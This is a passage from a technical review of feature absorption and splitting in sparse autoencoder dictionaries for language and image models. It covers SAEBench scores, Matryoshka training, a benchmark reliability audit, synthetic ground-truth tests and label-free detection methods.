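The score may count latents that have no effect on the answer, because it does not measure whether the model uses their contributions. Dvořák tested this by comparing a projection measure with the original ablation test on a different property, whether a token is capitalised. This projection measure is stricter than the SAEBench score with the published settings, because it counts a token only when one latent outside the main ones dominates the projection.

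The SAEBench score classified 12% of 130 tokens as absorbed, compared with 3% when a random direction replaced the probe direction. The ablation test found no absorption among 727 candidate tokens in Gemma 2 2B or 273 in Gemma 2 9B. Gemma 2 9B identified capitalised tokens with 91% accuracy, and the ablation test detected absorption for spelling at the same layer, at a rate of 4.5%, so neither the model's inability to identify capitalised tokens nor a failure of the test at that layer explains the lack of detected absorption.

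Dvořák suggests that the dictionary spreads capitalisation over several latents, so that one of them can dominate the projection on some tokens without replacing the main latent in the model's computation. The 95% confidence interval is 8% to 19% for the 12% figure and 1% to 8% for the random direction, so the difference is modest. The result comes from one property and one family of dictionaries, and the audit has not been peer-reviewed. The result is still a good reason to include a random direction as a baseline when applying the projection score to a new concept.

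The projection measure is better suited than the ablation rate to comparisons where the model's skill at the first-letter task varies. When Dvořák varied the model's accuracy on that task, the ablation rate changed, as described in the previous section, but the projection measure stayed at about 0.60.

### Results by width and L0

In SAEBench, absorption worsened as width increased from 4,000 to 65,000 in every design except Matryoshka, where the change was small. Karvonen and colleagues averaged these scores over dictionaries with an L0 between 40 and 200. They warn against using the averages to compare designs, because the designs have different L0 values within that range.

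Absorption was lower at higher L0. Chance contributions would push the score in the opposite direction, so they can't explain this trend and may make it look weaker than it is. The trend also matches the results of the original ablation test, which makes it one of the better supported findings about absorption.

All the dictionaries were trained for the same number of steps, so some of the width effect could come from the wider ones being less fully trained (see section 2).

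Karvonen and colleagues used Gemma Scope's dictionaries to extend the range of widths, testing 16,000, 65,000, 131,000 and about a million latents on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, at three layers of each model. The layers included layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, which the original test could not reach. Absorption again worsened with width in both models, but reconstruction and automated interpretability scores improved, so a researcher who looked only at those scores would miss the problem.

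The agreement between the two sets of dictionaries is good evidence for the direction of the width effect, but not for its size. Dvořák found that absorption varied with L0 in the same way in Gemma Scope dictionaries as in SAEBench's own dictionaries of the same design, but the Gemma Scope rates were about a third as high. Training details can therefore change absorption considerably even when the model, layer, width and design are the same.

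### Results by design and model

ReLU dictionaries had the most absorption of the seven designs. In the 2024 release, they had shown less absorption than the others, but the result reversed when the researchers adopted a newer training recipe. In an update to the post, Karvonen and colleagues attribute the earlier low scores to a high percentage of dead latents. This explanation fits the width trend, since a dictionary with many dead latents is effectively narrower than its nominal width.

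A dictionary design's reconstruction quality did not predict its absorption. Gated dictionaries, which use a separate step to decide whether each latent fires, preserved the model's predictions better than p-annealing dictionaries, which gradually change the sparsity penalty during training, but consistently had more absorption. Matryoshka dictionaries had the least absorption, despite only moderate reconstruction quality.

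Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns in Pythia-160M for the evaluations that rely on labelled concepts, including absorption. They suggest that the smaller model represents concepts such as spelling less well. If so, a probe direction is a less reliable reference, and a latent that departs from it may not be faulty. The software requires a probe F1 of at least 0.6, which should keep the worst probes out of the average, but the probe direction for a letter just above this limit is still unreliable. The paper bases its main conclusions on Gemma 2 2B for this reason, so the width results are better established for that model family than for language models in general.

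### How Matryoshka dictionaries are trained

A Matryoshka dictionary, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several smaller dictionaries. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train it to reconstruct the input several times, each time with a longer initial part of its list of latents. For Gemma 2 2B they used the first 2,048 latents, then the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and finally all 65,536. The loss is

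Σ ‖a − âₘ‖²

plus a term that revives dead latents. Here âₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the sum runs over the five values of m. The encoder runs only once, and BatchTopK selects the active latents from the whole dictionary.

The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the input by themselves, which favours general features that occur often. Latents near the end of the list contribute only to the last reconstruction, so they can be more specific.

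The two-feature model of absorption shows why this helps. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the first group and the latent for "short" is in the last. Absorption would not raise the error in an ordinary dictionary, but in the Matryoshka dictionary the first four reconstructions do not include the "short" latent. If the "starts with S" latent does not fire, each of these four misses that feature, and if the feature has strength 1, the total error rises by 4. Absorption would lower the loss only if the latent that fires instead reduced the five errors by more than 4 in total.

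This protection depends on the positions of the two latents. If both are in the first group, every reconstruction includes both, and absorption adds no error. If the specific latent is in the second group, absorption affects only one reconstruction and raises the error by 1.

The argument also depends on a narrow dictionary representing the general feature correctly. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *SAEBench* questions this, and the hedging results in section 2 support the objection. The inner dictionaries are narrow, so their general latents may include parts of child features. To account for this, the training method behind the dictionaries in *a bunch of matryoshka saes* lets the later reconstructions influence the early latents, because in toy models absorption and hedging pull the encoder in opposite directions and can partly cancel. The absorption score can therefore be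 low even when a general latent's direction is distorted.

### Evidence that the nested loss reduces absorption

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree. An ordinary dictionary with 20 latents showed absorption, as parent latents did not fire when their children did. A Matryoshka dictionary of the same size recovered the features almost exactly.

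They then trained dictionaries of several widths on a small language model for children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on words such as "she", "her" and "girl", and on female names including "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka dictionary of about 25,000 latents kept a broad latent for female words alongside specific ones for both names. The example is useful because it shows how one general latent changes across widths, which the first-letter scores do not show.

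On Gemma 2 2B, they used SAEBench to compare their dictionaries with the suite's other designs, keeping the data order and training settings the same. The results at a width of 65,536 and an L0 of 40 were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption score | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Main latents per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka dictionaries had fewer main latents, so the design reduced splitting as well as absorption. Their decoder directions also overlapped less. At the largest width tested, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the decoder directions of a Matryoshka dictionary, compared with 55% for a BatchTopK dictionary.

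Variations of the training loss help to show that the nesting is responsible. Bussmann and colleagues trained these dictionaries on 200 million tokens, with 65,000 latents:

| Change to the standard design | Absorption | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Three nested dictionaries instead of five | more | better preservation of the model's predictions |
| Ten nested dictionaries instead of five | slightly less | much worse preservation of predictions and lower interpretability scores |
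| Less weight on the smaller dictionaries | more | predictions preserved about as well as with BatchTopK |
| No influence of later reconstructions on earlier latents | less at low L0 | worse preservation of predictions and worse probing |

Absorption generally fell as the pressure from the inner dictionaries increased. An unrelated difference in training would be unlikely to produce this trend. The table also shows that reducing absorption further makes training take longer. The standard design with five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer to train than an ordinary dictionary.

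Matryoshka dictionaries often lost their advantage on SAEBench's evaluations above an L0 of 200. Their lead was clearest at a width of 65,000 and could be small or absent in narrower dictionaries. Tree SAEs, which assign parents explicitly, had similar absorption scores (see section 5). *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats redundancy and unstable latents as problems that remain after Matryoshka training, and proposes an additional method to reduce them. Absorption can also remain, as in the layer 0 dictionary described above, which had a mean score of 0.226 and scores above 0.75 for E and O.

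### Does splitting explain the other width effects?

Absorption was not the only score that worsened with width. Most designs also became worse at spurious correlation removal, an evaluation of whether a few latents contain a whole concept. The researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learns gender as well as profession. They then remove the latents most closely related to gender and test the classifier on biographies with every combination of gender and profession. The score is

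(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (best accuracy − accuracy before)

where the best accuracy comes from a classifier trained directly on profession. If removal raises accuracy from 60% to 75% and the best accuracy is 90%, the score is 0.5.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that splitting causes the decline. In the main results, they remove 20 latents. If gender has four latents in a narrow dictionary and 60 in a wide one, removing 20 eliminates gender from the narrow dictionary but leaves most of it in the wide one. A Matryoshka dictionary would be less affected because it keeps the general latent, and its score did generally improve with width.

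A simpler explanation is that 20 latents are a smaller share of a wide dictionary, about 0.5% of 4,096 but only 0.03% of 65,536. To test this, the researchers compared widths of 16,000 and 65,000 while removing between 5 and 500 latents. They report that designs without a hierarchy still became worse with width. However, according to the plot's caption, ReLU dictionaries, which have no hierarchy, improved as Matryoshka dictionaries did. The control therefore supports the claim for most designs, but not for ReLU.

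It also can't show that splitting is the cause, because absorption would have a similar effect. Removing a general gender latent does nothing on inputs where a more specific latent carries the gender direction. The paper mentions both possibilities. A researcher could distinguish them by counting the main gender latents at each width, then removing them all together. This should restore the wide dictionary's score if splitting is the cause, whereas under absorption part of the gender signal should remain on inputs where the main latents were inactive.

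## Testing whether a score is reliable

A gap between the absorption scores of a narrow and a wide dictionary may come from their widths. It may also come from random choices in scoring or training, or from something other than absorption that affects the score. Four separate tests help to tell these apart:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the score repeat? | Rerun the whole evaluation on the same dictionary with new random seeds |
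| Does it survive retraining? | Train the same design again from new starting weights and score each copy |
| Does it track the truth? | Score dictionaries of artificial data whose features are known |
| Does it separate dictionaries that differ? | Compare the gap between widths or designs with the spread among retrained copies |

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that repeating a measurement can reveal its noise without showing that it tracks how well a dictionary recovers features. For example, a score that was always 0.2 would be useless, even though it would stay the same across repeated measurements and any retraining.

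### An audit of SAEBench

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) applied such tests to six evaluations from SAEBench. It left out the absorption score because Chanin regards it as a diagnostic for one failure, not a measure of general quality. The audit's figures therefore don't estimate the noise in an absorption score, but researchers can apply its methods to one.

To measure repeatability, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one Gemma Scope dictionary of about 65,000 latents, from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each run used a new seed and recomputed the activations instead of loading saved ones. Some of the results were:

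| Evaluation | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing on 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

The minimum reliable difference applies to two dictionaries scored once each. If each score has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between them has a standard deviation of σ√2. Five runs give only a rough estimate, s, of the true σ, so the multiplier for 95% confidence comes from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom. It is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, which gives

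2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

Averaging several runs of each dictionary lowers the threshold. With S runs of each, it becomes

t × s × √(2/S)

where t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This works out at about 2.27s for three runs and 1.46s for five. The paper gives 1.6s and 1.0s, apparently because it omitted the factor of √2 from its own formula. The value of s also varied by up to a factor of two across four dictionaries from three model families, so a careful comparison needs its own estimate.

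The audit is also relevant to the evidence in section 7 that spurious correlation removal worsens with width. When Chanin removed 20 latents, a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents scored 0.363 and the one of 65,000 scored 0.263, each averaged over five runs. This gap is many times larger than the noise. When Chanin removed 500 latents, the wider dictionary scored higher, at 0.351 against 0.302. Both results are repeatable, so which width scores better depends on how many latents are removed.

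### Small differences between dictionaries

To test whether the metrics can separate similar dictionaries, Chanin trained 12 Matryoshka dictionaries of 32,768 latents, using three seeds for each of four variants. The variants differed only in how many nested sizes the training loss sampled at each step, from one to four. Chanin scored nine checkpoints from each run and divided the variation in each of 34 metrics into differences between variants, between seeds of the same variant, and between checkpoints of the same run.

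In simulations of pure noise, the variants accounted for more than 20% of the variation in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials. Only seven of the 34 metrics exceeded that 20% threshold. Four of them describe reconstruction or the share of live latents. Two come from sparse probing on 113 datasets, and the last comes from RAVEL, which tests whether editing latents can change one attribute of an entity without changing others. For nine metrics, each of the three seeds had a different best variant, though Chanin notes that this count alone is no higher than expected by chance.

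The other 27 metrics may still detect larger differences. On a separate set of four dictionaries that differed in design and L0, the average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants. Noise is unlikely to explain the gap between the absorption scores in section 7, which were 0.49 for BatchTopK dictionaries and 0.05 for Matryoshka dictionaries, but the scores for two widths of the same design may differ much less.

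Chanin also led the original absorption study and is a co-author of SAEBench, so an audit by outside researchers would be a useful check.

### A worked calculation for absorption

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a sparse autoencoder design shows more feature absorption at 65,536 latents than at 16,384. All the scores in this example are invented.

The researcher first scores one narrow dictionary five times. Each run must retrain the letter probes, because reusing the saved setup would hide any noise they add. Five full runs take about five hours on one graphics card, based on the times in section 7. The scores are 0.212, 0.205, 0.218, 0.209 and 0.216, so their standard deviation s is 0.00524 and the minimum reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.00524 ≈ 0.021. A wide dictionary scores 0.247, which is 0.035 above the first narrow score. This gap is larger than the minimum, so noise in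 the scoring is unlikely to explain it.

The researcher then trains two more dictionaries at each width, with new seeds:

| Training seed | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.212 | 0.247 |
| 2 | 0.241 | 0.228 |
| 3 | 0.186 | 0.281 |
| Mean | 0.213 | 0.252 |
| Standard deviation | 0.028 | 0.027 |

The pooled standard deviation is 0.027, about five times the scoring noise. With three dictionaries per width, the threshold is 2.27 × 0.027 ≈ 0.062, which is larger than the 0.039 gap between the means. The results therefore don't establish an effect of width, even though the comparison looked convincing for one pair of dictionaries. Scoring the same six dictionaries more often would hardly help, because most of the variation comes from training. If the gap and the spread stayed the same, the researcher would need six seeds per width to pass the threshold.

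In this example, width accounts for about 50% of the variation, but with two widths and three seeds, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 15% of the time. Although 50% is far above the audit's 20% mark, that mark applies to four variants with three seeds and nine checkpoints each. A study with a different layout needs its own simulation of the noise level.

The spread in absorption between letters can't replace s in the formula, because it doesn't show how much the mean would change on a rerun. A large spread means that some letters have much more absorption than others in one dictionary. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) lists this spread among the standard outputs of the absorption evaluation.

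One of the audit's criteria doesn't apply to absorption. Chanin treats a quality metric as suspect if it gets worse while a dictionary trains, as spurious correlation removal did at many settings. But absorption itself may increase during training, as Ghosh and colleagues' results for ReLU dictionaries suggest (see section 2), so a rising absorption score can be correct.

Chanin's damaged dictionaries are more useful as controls. In one, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the latents. The sparse probing score barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, because it uses only the encoder. The SAEBench absorption score uses both the encoder and the decoder, and its response should depend on the settings. The main latents in a shuffled dictionary would contribute almost nothing to the probe direction. With the published settings, small contributions from other latents would push the score close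 to 1. With a high minimum cosine, few latents would qualify as absorbing, and the score would be close to 0. A broken dictionary could therefore appear to have full absorption or none, so reports should always give the score alongside the main latents' recall.

### Comparing scores with known features

No one has a complete list of a language model's true features, so checking a score against the true features requires artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard dataset with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 form 128 trees, and the other 5,504 are outside the trees. Each tree has a root and three levels below it, and every feature above the lowest level has four children, which makes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features per tree. A child can occur only with its parent, and at most one of a parent's children can occur at a time.

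The most common features have a base frequency of 40% and the rarest 0.05%, and a typical input contains about 34 features. The benchmark includes weak random correlations between features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training dictionaries of 4,096 latents, each of which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100. They deliberately chose a width smaller than the number of features, and they assume the same is true for language models.

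Three of the benchmark's scores compare a dictionary with the truth:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one by decoder direction and averages the absolute cosines of the pairs.
- Mean F1 assigns each latent to the feature with the nearest direction and measures how accurately the latent's firing detects that feature.
- Uniqueness is the number of different features assigned in this way, divided by the number of latents.

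No dictionary design had a mean F1 above about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain most of the information that the dictionaries miss.

Matryoshka dictionaries had the best F1 and MCC despite poor reconstruction, and they kept this lead when the researchers made the trees six levels deep, with two children per parent. Less absorption could explain this, but the paper does not report an absorption score, and splitting or hedging could also lower F1 and MCC.

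The two-feature example from section 1 shows how absorption would affect these scores. The parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, and absorption is complete. The parent latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, so its F1 is 0.89. The absorbing latent points about equally towards both features, but its nearest feature would usually be the parent, because parents in SynthSAEBench are on average slightly stronger than their children. Scored as a detector of the parent, it has a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33. Mean F1 would therefore be 0.61 and uniqueness 0.5, while the MCC would still be about 0.85.

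Absorption can also be measured directly in this kind of data, because the benchmark records which features are present. For the latent that matches a parent, a researcher can calculate

P(fires | parent present without the child) − P(fires | parent and child present)

If the parent's latent fires on 95% of inputs with the parent alone and 40% of inputs with both, the difference is 55 percentage points. The researcher should also check that the child's latent writes partly in the parent's direction, since interference from other features could also stop the parent's latent from firing. The researcher can then train a probe for each parent, calculate the usual absorption score, and check whether it ranks many dictionaries in the same order as the direct measurement. Repeating this at widths such as 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 would show whether the score follows real changes in absorption as width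 increases.

The audit did this for other metrics, using 35 dictionaries of five designs. With 16 latents, sparse probing had a rank correlation with MCC of 0.49 to 0.87, depending on how the task combined features the dictionaries could represent. Scores for spurious correlation removal had a correlation with MCC of +0.65 when Chanin removed 10 latents and −0.64 with 500 removed, so better dictionaries tended to score lower at 500. Even with 10 removed, a perfect dictionary built from the true features ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Section 7's results on spurious correlation removal are therefore weak evidence about splitting, especially where the researchers removed many latents.

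### How realistic the artificial data are

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that features in SynthSAEBench overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. The benchmark also reproduces several results from language models, including the trade-off between precision and recall as L0 changes. These similarities are encouraging, but the researchers chose settings such as the number of features and the depth of the trees without knowing the true values for language models. Every feature in the benchmark is also a single direction, which may not be true of all concepts in a language model.

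The trees also branch less than the spelling hierarchy. Each parent has at most four direct children, whereas "starts with S" has hundreds of words below it. An absorption score that works on these trees could still fail when many rare children each absorb a small part of the parent.

Results on artificial data can also depend on how often or how strongly the features occur. In the audit, the correlation between MCC and spurious correlation removal ranged from −0.10 to +0.90 when Chanin changed these properties. These figures are imprecise because they come from only five trained dictionaries per version of the data.

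*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a different ranking of designs on SynthSAEBench. TopK came first and Matryoshka last with both 20 and 100 active latents. With 100, the TopK dictionary had a mean maximum cosine similarity of 0.825 with the true features, and the Matryoshka dictionary had 0.375. However, the study used its own training settings and a nearest-match score instead of one-to-one matching, and 100 active latents is far more than the 34 features typically present. The Matryoshka result therefore needs replication with matched settings before it can support a claim about absorption.

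### Does the projection measure over-report?

Dvořák compared the ablation test with a projection measure on four properties other than the first letter: a token's last letter, whether the token is capitalised, whether it is all in capitals, and whether it has one of several common suffixes. Dvořák set the ratio for a dominant latent at 3. SAEBench averages fractions instead of looking for a dominant latent, so the test provides only indirect evidence about its published score.

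Absorption on last letters rose as L0 fell, as it does on first letters. At medium and high L0, it was more common on last letters than on first letters. Absorption is therefore not limited to the original first-letter task, although both tasks concern spelling.

The two measures gave different results for capitalisation. The projection measure counted 12% of tokens, compared with 3% for a random direction, while the ablation test counted none (see section 7). The projection measure's figure for spelling was much higher, at 53%. By a rough calculation, the 9-point difference between capitalisation and the random direction has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain.

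Besides the controls in section 7, Dvořák reduced the model's accuracy on first letters to about 90%, close to its accuracy on capitalisation. The ablation test still found absorption on 1.7% to 3.5% of the spelling tokens. Lower accuracy therefore doesn't explain why the test found no absorption for capitalisation.

Dvořák stresses that only capitalisation had enough tokens for a firm result. The other structural properties had between 9 and 33 tokens. The test is a good reason to run both measures on any new concept, but it comes from a single unreviewed report, so it is not a basis for correcting published scores.

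Chanin and colleagues believe that their ablation rate is too low, while Dvořák suspects that the projection measure is too high. Both could be right, because the two measures make different errors. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 1,000 tokens and absorption occurs on 100 of them:

| Measure | Absorbed tokens counted | Other tokens counted | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 30 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 3% |
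| Projection | 90 of 100 | 60 of 900 | 15% |

The true rate in this invented example is 10%. The ablation test misses shared and partial absorption (see section 6). The projection measure detects more of this absorption, but also counts latents that point towards the probe direction without affecting the answer.

The zero for capitalisation could be an underestimate if the dictionary spreads this property over several latents, as Dvořák suggests. A researcher could test this by taking the tokens that only the projection measure counts and removing the probe direction from all the contributing latents at once. If the model's answer changes, the latents jointly represent the property and the ablation test has missed it. If the answer doesn't change, the projection measure has probably counted too many tokens.

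### Other choices that can change the score

**Probe training.** In the audit, increasing the probe's training batch size from 16 to 64 lowered the correlation between spurious correlation removal and MCC from 0.79 to 0.54. For absorption, a researcher can retrain each letter's probe with different seeds, penalties and training tokens, then compare the resulting directions. If two directions in Gemma 2 2B have a cosine of 0.95, a latent with a cosine of 0.12 to the first would typically have a cosine between 0.107 and 0.121 to the second. A change this small could still move a latent across the 0.025 threshold if it started close to it.

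The original test examines at most 200 missed tokens per letter. If the main latents miss 1,000 of a letter's 3,000 tokens and 30% of the sampled misses are absorbed, the estimated absorption rate is 10%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points from sampling alone. The tokens are not independent, since one latent may absorb "short", "Short" and "SHORT" together, so resampling whole word families gives a more realistic margin than resampling tokens. Comparing two dictionaries letter by letter on the same tokens removes only some of the variation between letters, because the letters with high absorption differ between dictionaries.

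**Thresholds.** *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the SAEBench scoring rule and allows at most three absorbing latents, each with a cosine of at least 0.1. These values match neither the 2024 nor the 2025 settings in section 7. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, a random direction would almost never reach a cosine of 0.1. In GPT-2, which has 768, about 0.3% of random directions would, or roughly one latent for every seven tokens if 50 latents are active on each token. The stricter threshold removes most chance contributions, but it would also exclude real cases with cosines between 0.05 and 0.1 (see section 6).

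**Choice of main latents.** Chanin and colleagues selected each letter's single best latent once by the cosine similarity between its encoder direction and the probe, and once by a sparse probe limited to one latent. The two methods gave nearly identical F1 scores across layers 0 to 9. The number of main latents is a greater risk to the score's reliability, because a second latent close to the F1 threshold may count as a main latent in one run and an absorbing latent in the next. Researchers should record this number for every run and repeat the calculation with it held fixed.

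Most of these checks need few extra model runs. Once a program has saved each active latent's contribution to the probe direction, it can apply new thresholds to the saved values. With five probe seeds, three F1 thresholds and three minimum cosines, each dictionary has 45 scores. If the wider dictionaries score higher in 43 of the 45 settings, the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice. The 45 scores come from the same dictionaries, so they can't replace training more dictionaries with different seeds.

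## Splitting and absorption that the scores miss

The first-letter test and the SAEBench score cover only 26 concepts, one for each letter a word can start with. With three main latents per letter, those concepts account for 78 latents, or 0.12% of a dictionary of 65,536. Karvonen and colleagues explain absorption with examples like "pig" implying "mammal" and "red" implying "colour", but their score tests only first letters. To find absorption in the rest of a dictionary, a researcher has to label more concepts or use a method that doesn't need labels.

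### Absorption in families of meaning

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* takes the first route, with ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. The family is the general concept and its members are the specific ones. The researchers scored dictionaries of GPT-2 Small with 24,576 latents and a target L0 of 120, using ordinary text in which the members occur:

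| Design | Mean family absorption | Standard deviation over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 52.7% | 18.0 |
| BatchTopK | 55.2% | 1.4 |
| Matryoshka | 46.4% | 3.6 |
| Subspace-aware | 23.9% | 4.4 |

The BatchTopK dictionaries scored 25.3% on first letters, less than half their score on families. The two tests use different text, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but a low score on letters doesn't guarantee a low score on meanings. Among the three ordinary designs, BatchTopK had the least full absorption on letters, but Matryoshka did best on families. By the three-seed rule in section 8, Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK is larger than the noise, but its lead over TopK is not.

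The subspace-aware design replaces single latents with groups of six that switch on together, so one group can represent a feature with several dimensions. The family test favors this design because it treats each group as one unit and doesn't count any absorption inside it. With groups of two instead of six, family absorption rose to 43.4%, close to the Matryoshka figure. First-letter absorption, which the researchers scored latent by latent for every design, rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%. The first-letter improvement is therefore better evidence than the family score that the design reduces absorption.

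### Soft absorption in image models

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* measures hierarchy without labels, in dictionaries for three image encoders. The researchers used 500,000 images to link latents by P(parent fires | child fires), then tested the links on another 500,000. Two of their measures bear on absorption:

- Activation dominance is the share of inputs on which the parent fires at least as strongly as the child, among inputs where both fire.
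- Conditional correlation is the rank correlation between the parent's activation and that of its strongest child, over inputs where at least one child fires.

Low values suggest partial absorption (see section 1) of a kind the paper calls soft absorption, in which the parent weakens as the child gets stronger. In the two-feature model, if the parent feature has strength s and the child latent has activation z, the parent latent only has to supply s − δz. When the strengths of the two features are unrelated, the correlation is zero for a faithful dictionary and negative for an absorbing one.

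TopK dictionaries scored poorly on both measures. Matryoshka designs reduced hard absorption, in which the parent feature doesn't fire at all, but soft absorption remained.

Like the families built from joint firing in section 5, the method can't count hard absorption. The matching pursuit design produced an empty graph on the CLIP encoder. Low dominance can also have a harmless cause. In the paper's example, an image may clearly show an egg but not whether it came from a chicken.

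### Searching for pairs with shared effects

Another label-free approach does look for parents that have switched off. An absorbing latent and its parent both write the general direction, so removing either one should have some of the same effects later in the model, but the two never fire on the same token. A pair of latents with similar effects and no shared tokens is therefore a candidate for absorption.

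A small research team tried this on Gemma 2 2B, using two Gemma Scope dictionaries from different layers:

1. They recorded which latents in the earlier dictionary fire together, over about a million prompts.
2. They removed latents from the earlier dictionary and recorded the change in each latent of the later one. This list of changes is the latent's effect vector.
3. For pairs that never fired together, they calculated the cosine between the two effect vectors.
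4. They compared the cosines with their own judgement of which pairs looked like absorption, after trying a few prompts.

The cosines did not fall into the two groups the team had hoped for, with absorption in the higher one. Convincing examples turned up at both ends of the range. Some high-scoring pairs seemed unrelated, and others fired together on a suitable prompt. For example, a latent for words starting with E and one for elephants and their relatives might both fire on "elephant". Pairs of single-word latents were also a problem, since latents for "Barack" and "Obama" would have similar effects but could never fire on the same token.

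The ranking itself seems to be part of the problem. Suppose the later dictionary has one latent for the general feature and one for the specific feature. Removing the absorbing latent changes both, and removing the parent changes only the general one, so the effect vectors are (1, 1) and (1, 0), with a cosine of 0.71. Two children of an ideal split write the same direction and have a cosine of 1, so they rank above real absorption.

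The method also fails if the later dictionary absorbs the feature in the same way. Each removal then changes a different later latent, so the cosine is zero. The team thought a dictionary from the same layer with a different seed might work best, but Gemma Scope doesn't provide one (see section 2). Their result is evidence against this version of the search, but it isn't an estimate of how common absorption is.

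They also described a related case that doesn't require a hierarchy of features. If "deception" and "Monday" sometimes occur together, a dictionary could learn three latents, for deception on other days, Mondays without deception, and deception on a Monday. At most one of these fires on any input, whereas separate latents for "deception" and "Monday" would both fire when the two occur together. The first-letter test can't detect this because it checks only for parent latents that fail to fire on specific words.

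### The encoder–decoder asymmetry

Absorption should also be visible in the weights. In the two-feature model, the parent's encoder subtracts the child's direction, and the child's decoder adds the parent's. At full absorption, the cosine similarity is −0.71 between the two encoder directions and +0.71 between the two decoder directions. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this asymmetry to detect absorption and perhaps to recover hierarchies, but they warn that the asymmetry may have other causes.

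Ordinary overlap between features can produce the same pattern as absorption. Suppose a dictionary correctly learns two features whose directions, f₁ and f₂, have a cosine of c. To detect each feature without interference from the other, the encoders have to point along f₁ − cf₂ and f₂ − cf₁. The encoders then have a cosine of −c with each other, and the decoders have a cosine of +c. At c = 0.71, this is exactly the pattern of full absorption.

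The two cases can be impossible to tell apart. In the two-feature model with fixed strengths, every input is zero, f₁ or f₁ + f₂. A dictionary with the directions f₁ and f₁ + f₂ shows absorption if the true features are "starts with S" and "short", but it is faithful if they are "a word in S other than short" and "short", with overlapping directions. Both descriptions produce the same inputs, so the activations and weights are not enough to distinguish them. Variation in strength can help, because it shows whether f₁ changes independently on "short". Otherwise, distinguishing them requires a label or evidence that the model uses f₁ separately on "short", such as the projection experiment in section 6.

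This fits *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which defines a concept as a set of inputs. The inputs on which a latent fires form one set, and the inputs that belong to the human concept form another. A gap in the latent is then a mismatch between the two sets, and measuring it requires the human set.

Clean splits can also produce the asymmetry. For example, an uppercase latent and a lowercase latent may have similar decoder directions while their encoders respond to letter case in opposite ways. The asymmetry is more useful for separating absorption from hedging, where the child's direction has a positive sign in both the encoder and decoder of the parent latent. It can also narrow a list of candidates before they are tested with labels.

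### What a count of splits mixes together

The k-sparse rule counts an extra latent whenever it improves detection of a letter. The extra latent may capture a real subcategory, such as base64 strings that encode readable text, or it may reflect a split by context or letter case, as with the two latents for L. Counts based on decoder cosines can also include near-duplicates, which are pairs of latents with almost the same decoder direction.

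Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, looked for near-duplicate latents in Gemma Scope. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In one dictionary of about 262,000 latents, every such neighbour was dead across more than 250 million tokens. Decoder matching would count these pairs as splits, while activation matching would find only one working latent in each. Close neighbours were more common in a dictionary for the image model Inception-v1. These may be working duplicates, since an L1 penalty does little to discourage two latents from sharing one activation.

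Firing patterns separate some of these cases. Working duplicates fire together, while subcategories and case variants mostly don't. A subcategory and a context division can have identical scores, so telling them apart requires reading the text they fire on.

### Continuous features

Splitting can also occur where there are no natural subcategories. Some features vary continuously in several dimensions, tracing a shape that researchers call a feature manifold. In Mistral-7B, activations for the months form a ring in calendar order. The subspace-aware paper found 77 latents in an ordinary dictionary that respond to month names. The 12 that contribute most to the ring supplied only 28% of the group's activation.

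A dictionary can cover a circle by giving each latent a short arc, which is called tiling. If only one latent may fire at a time, keeping the error within 10% of the circle's radius takes 32 latents, and keeping it within 1% takes 315. For a feature with d dimensions and k latents allowed to fire, the paper proves that the number needed grows at least as fast as

(t / ε)^((d − k)/k)

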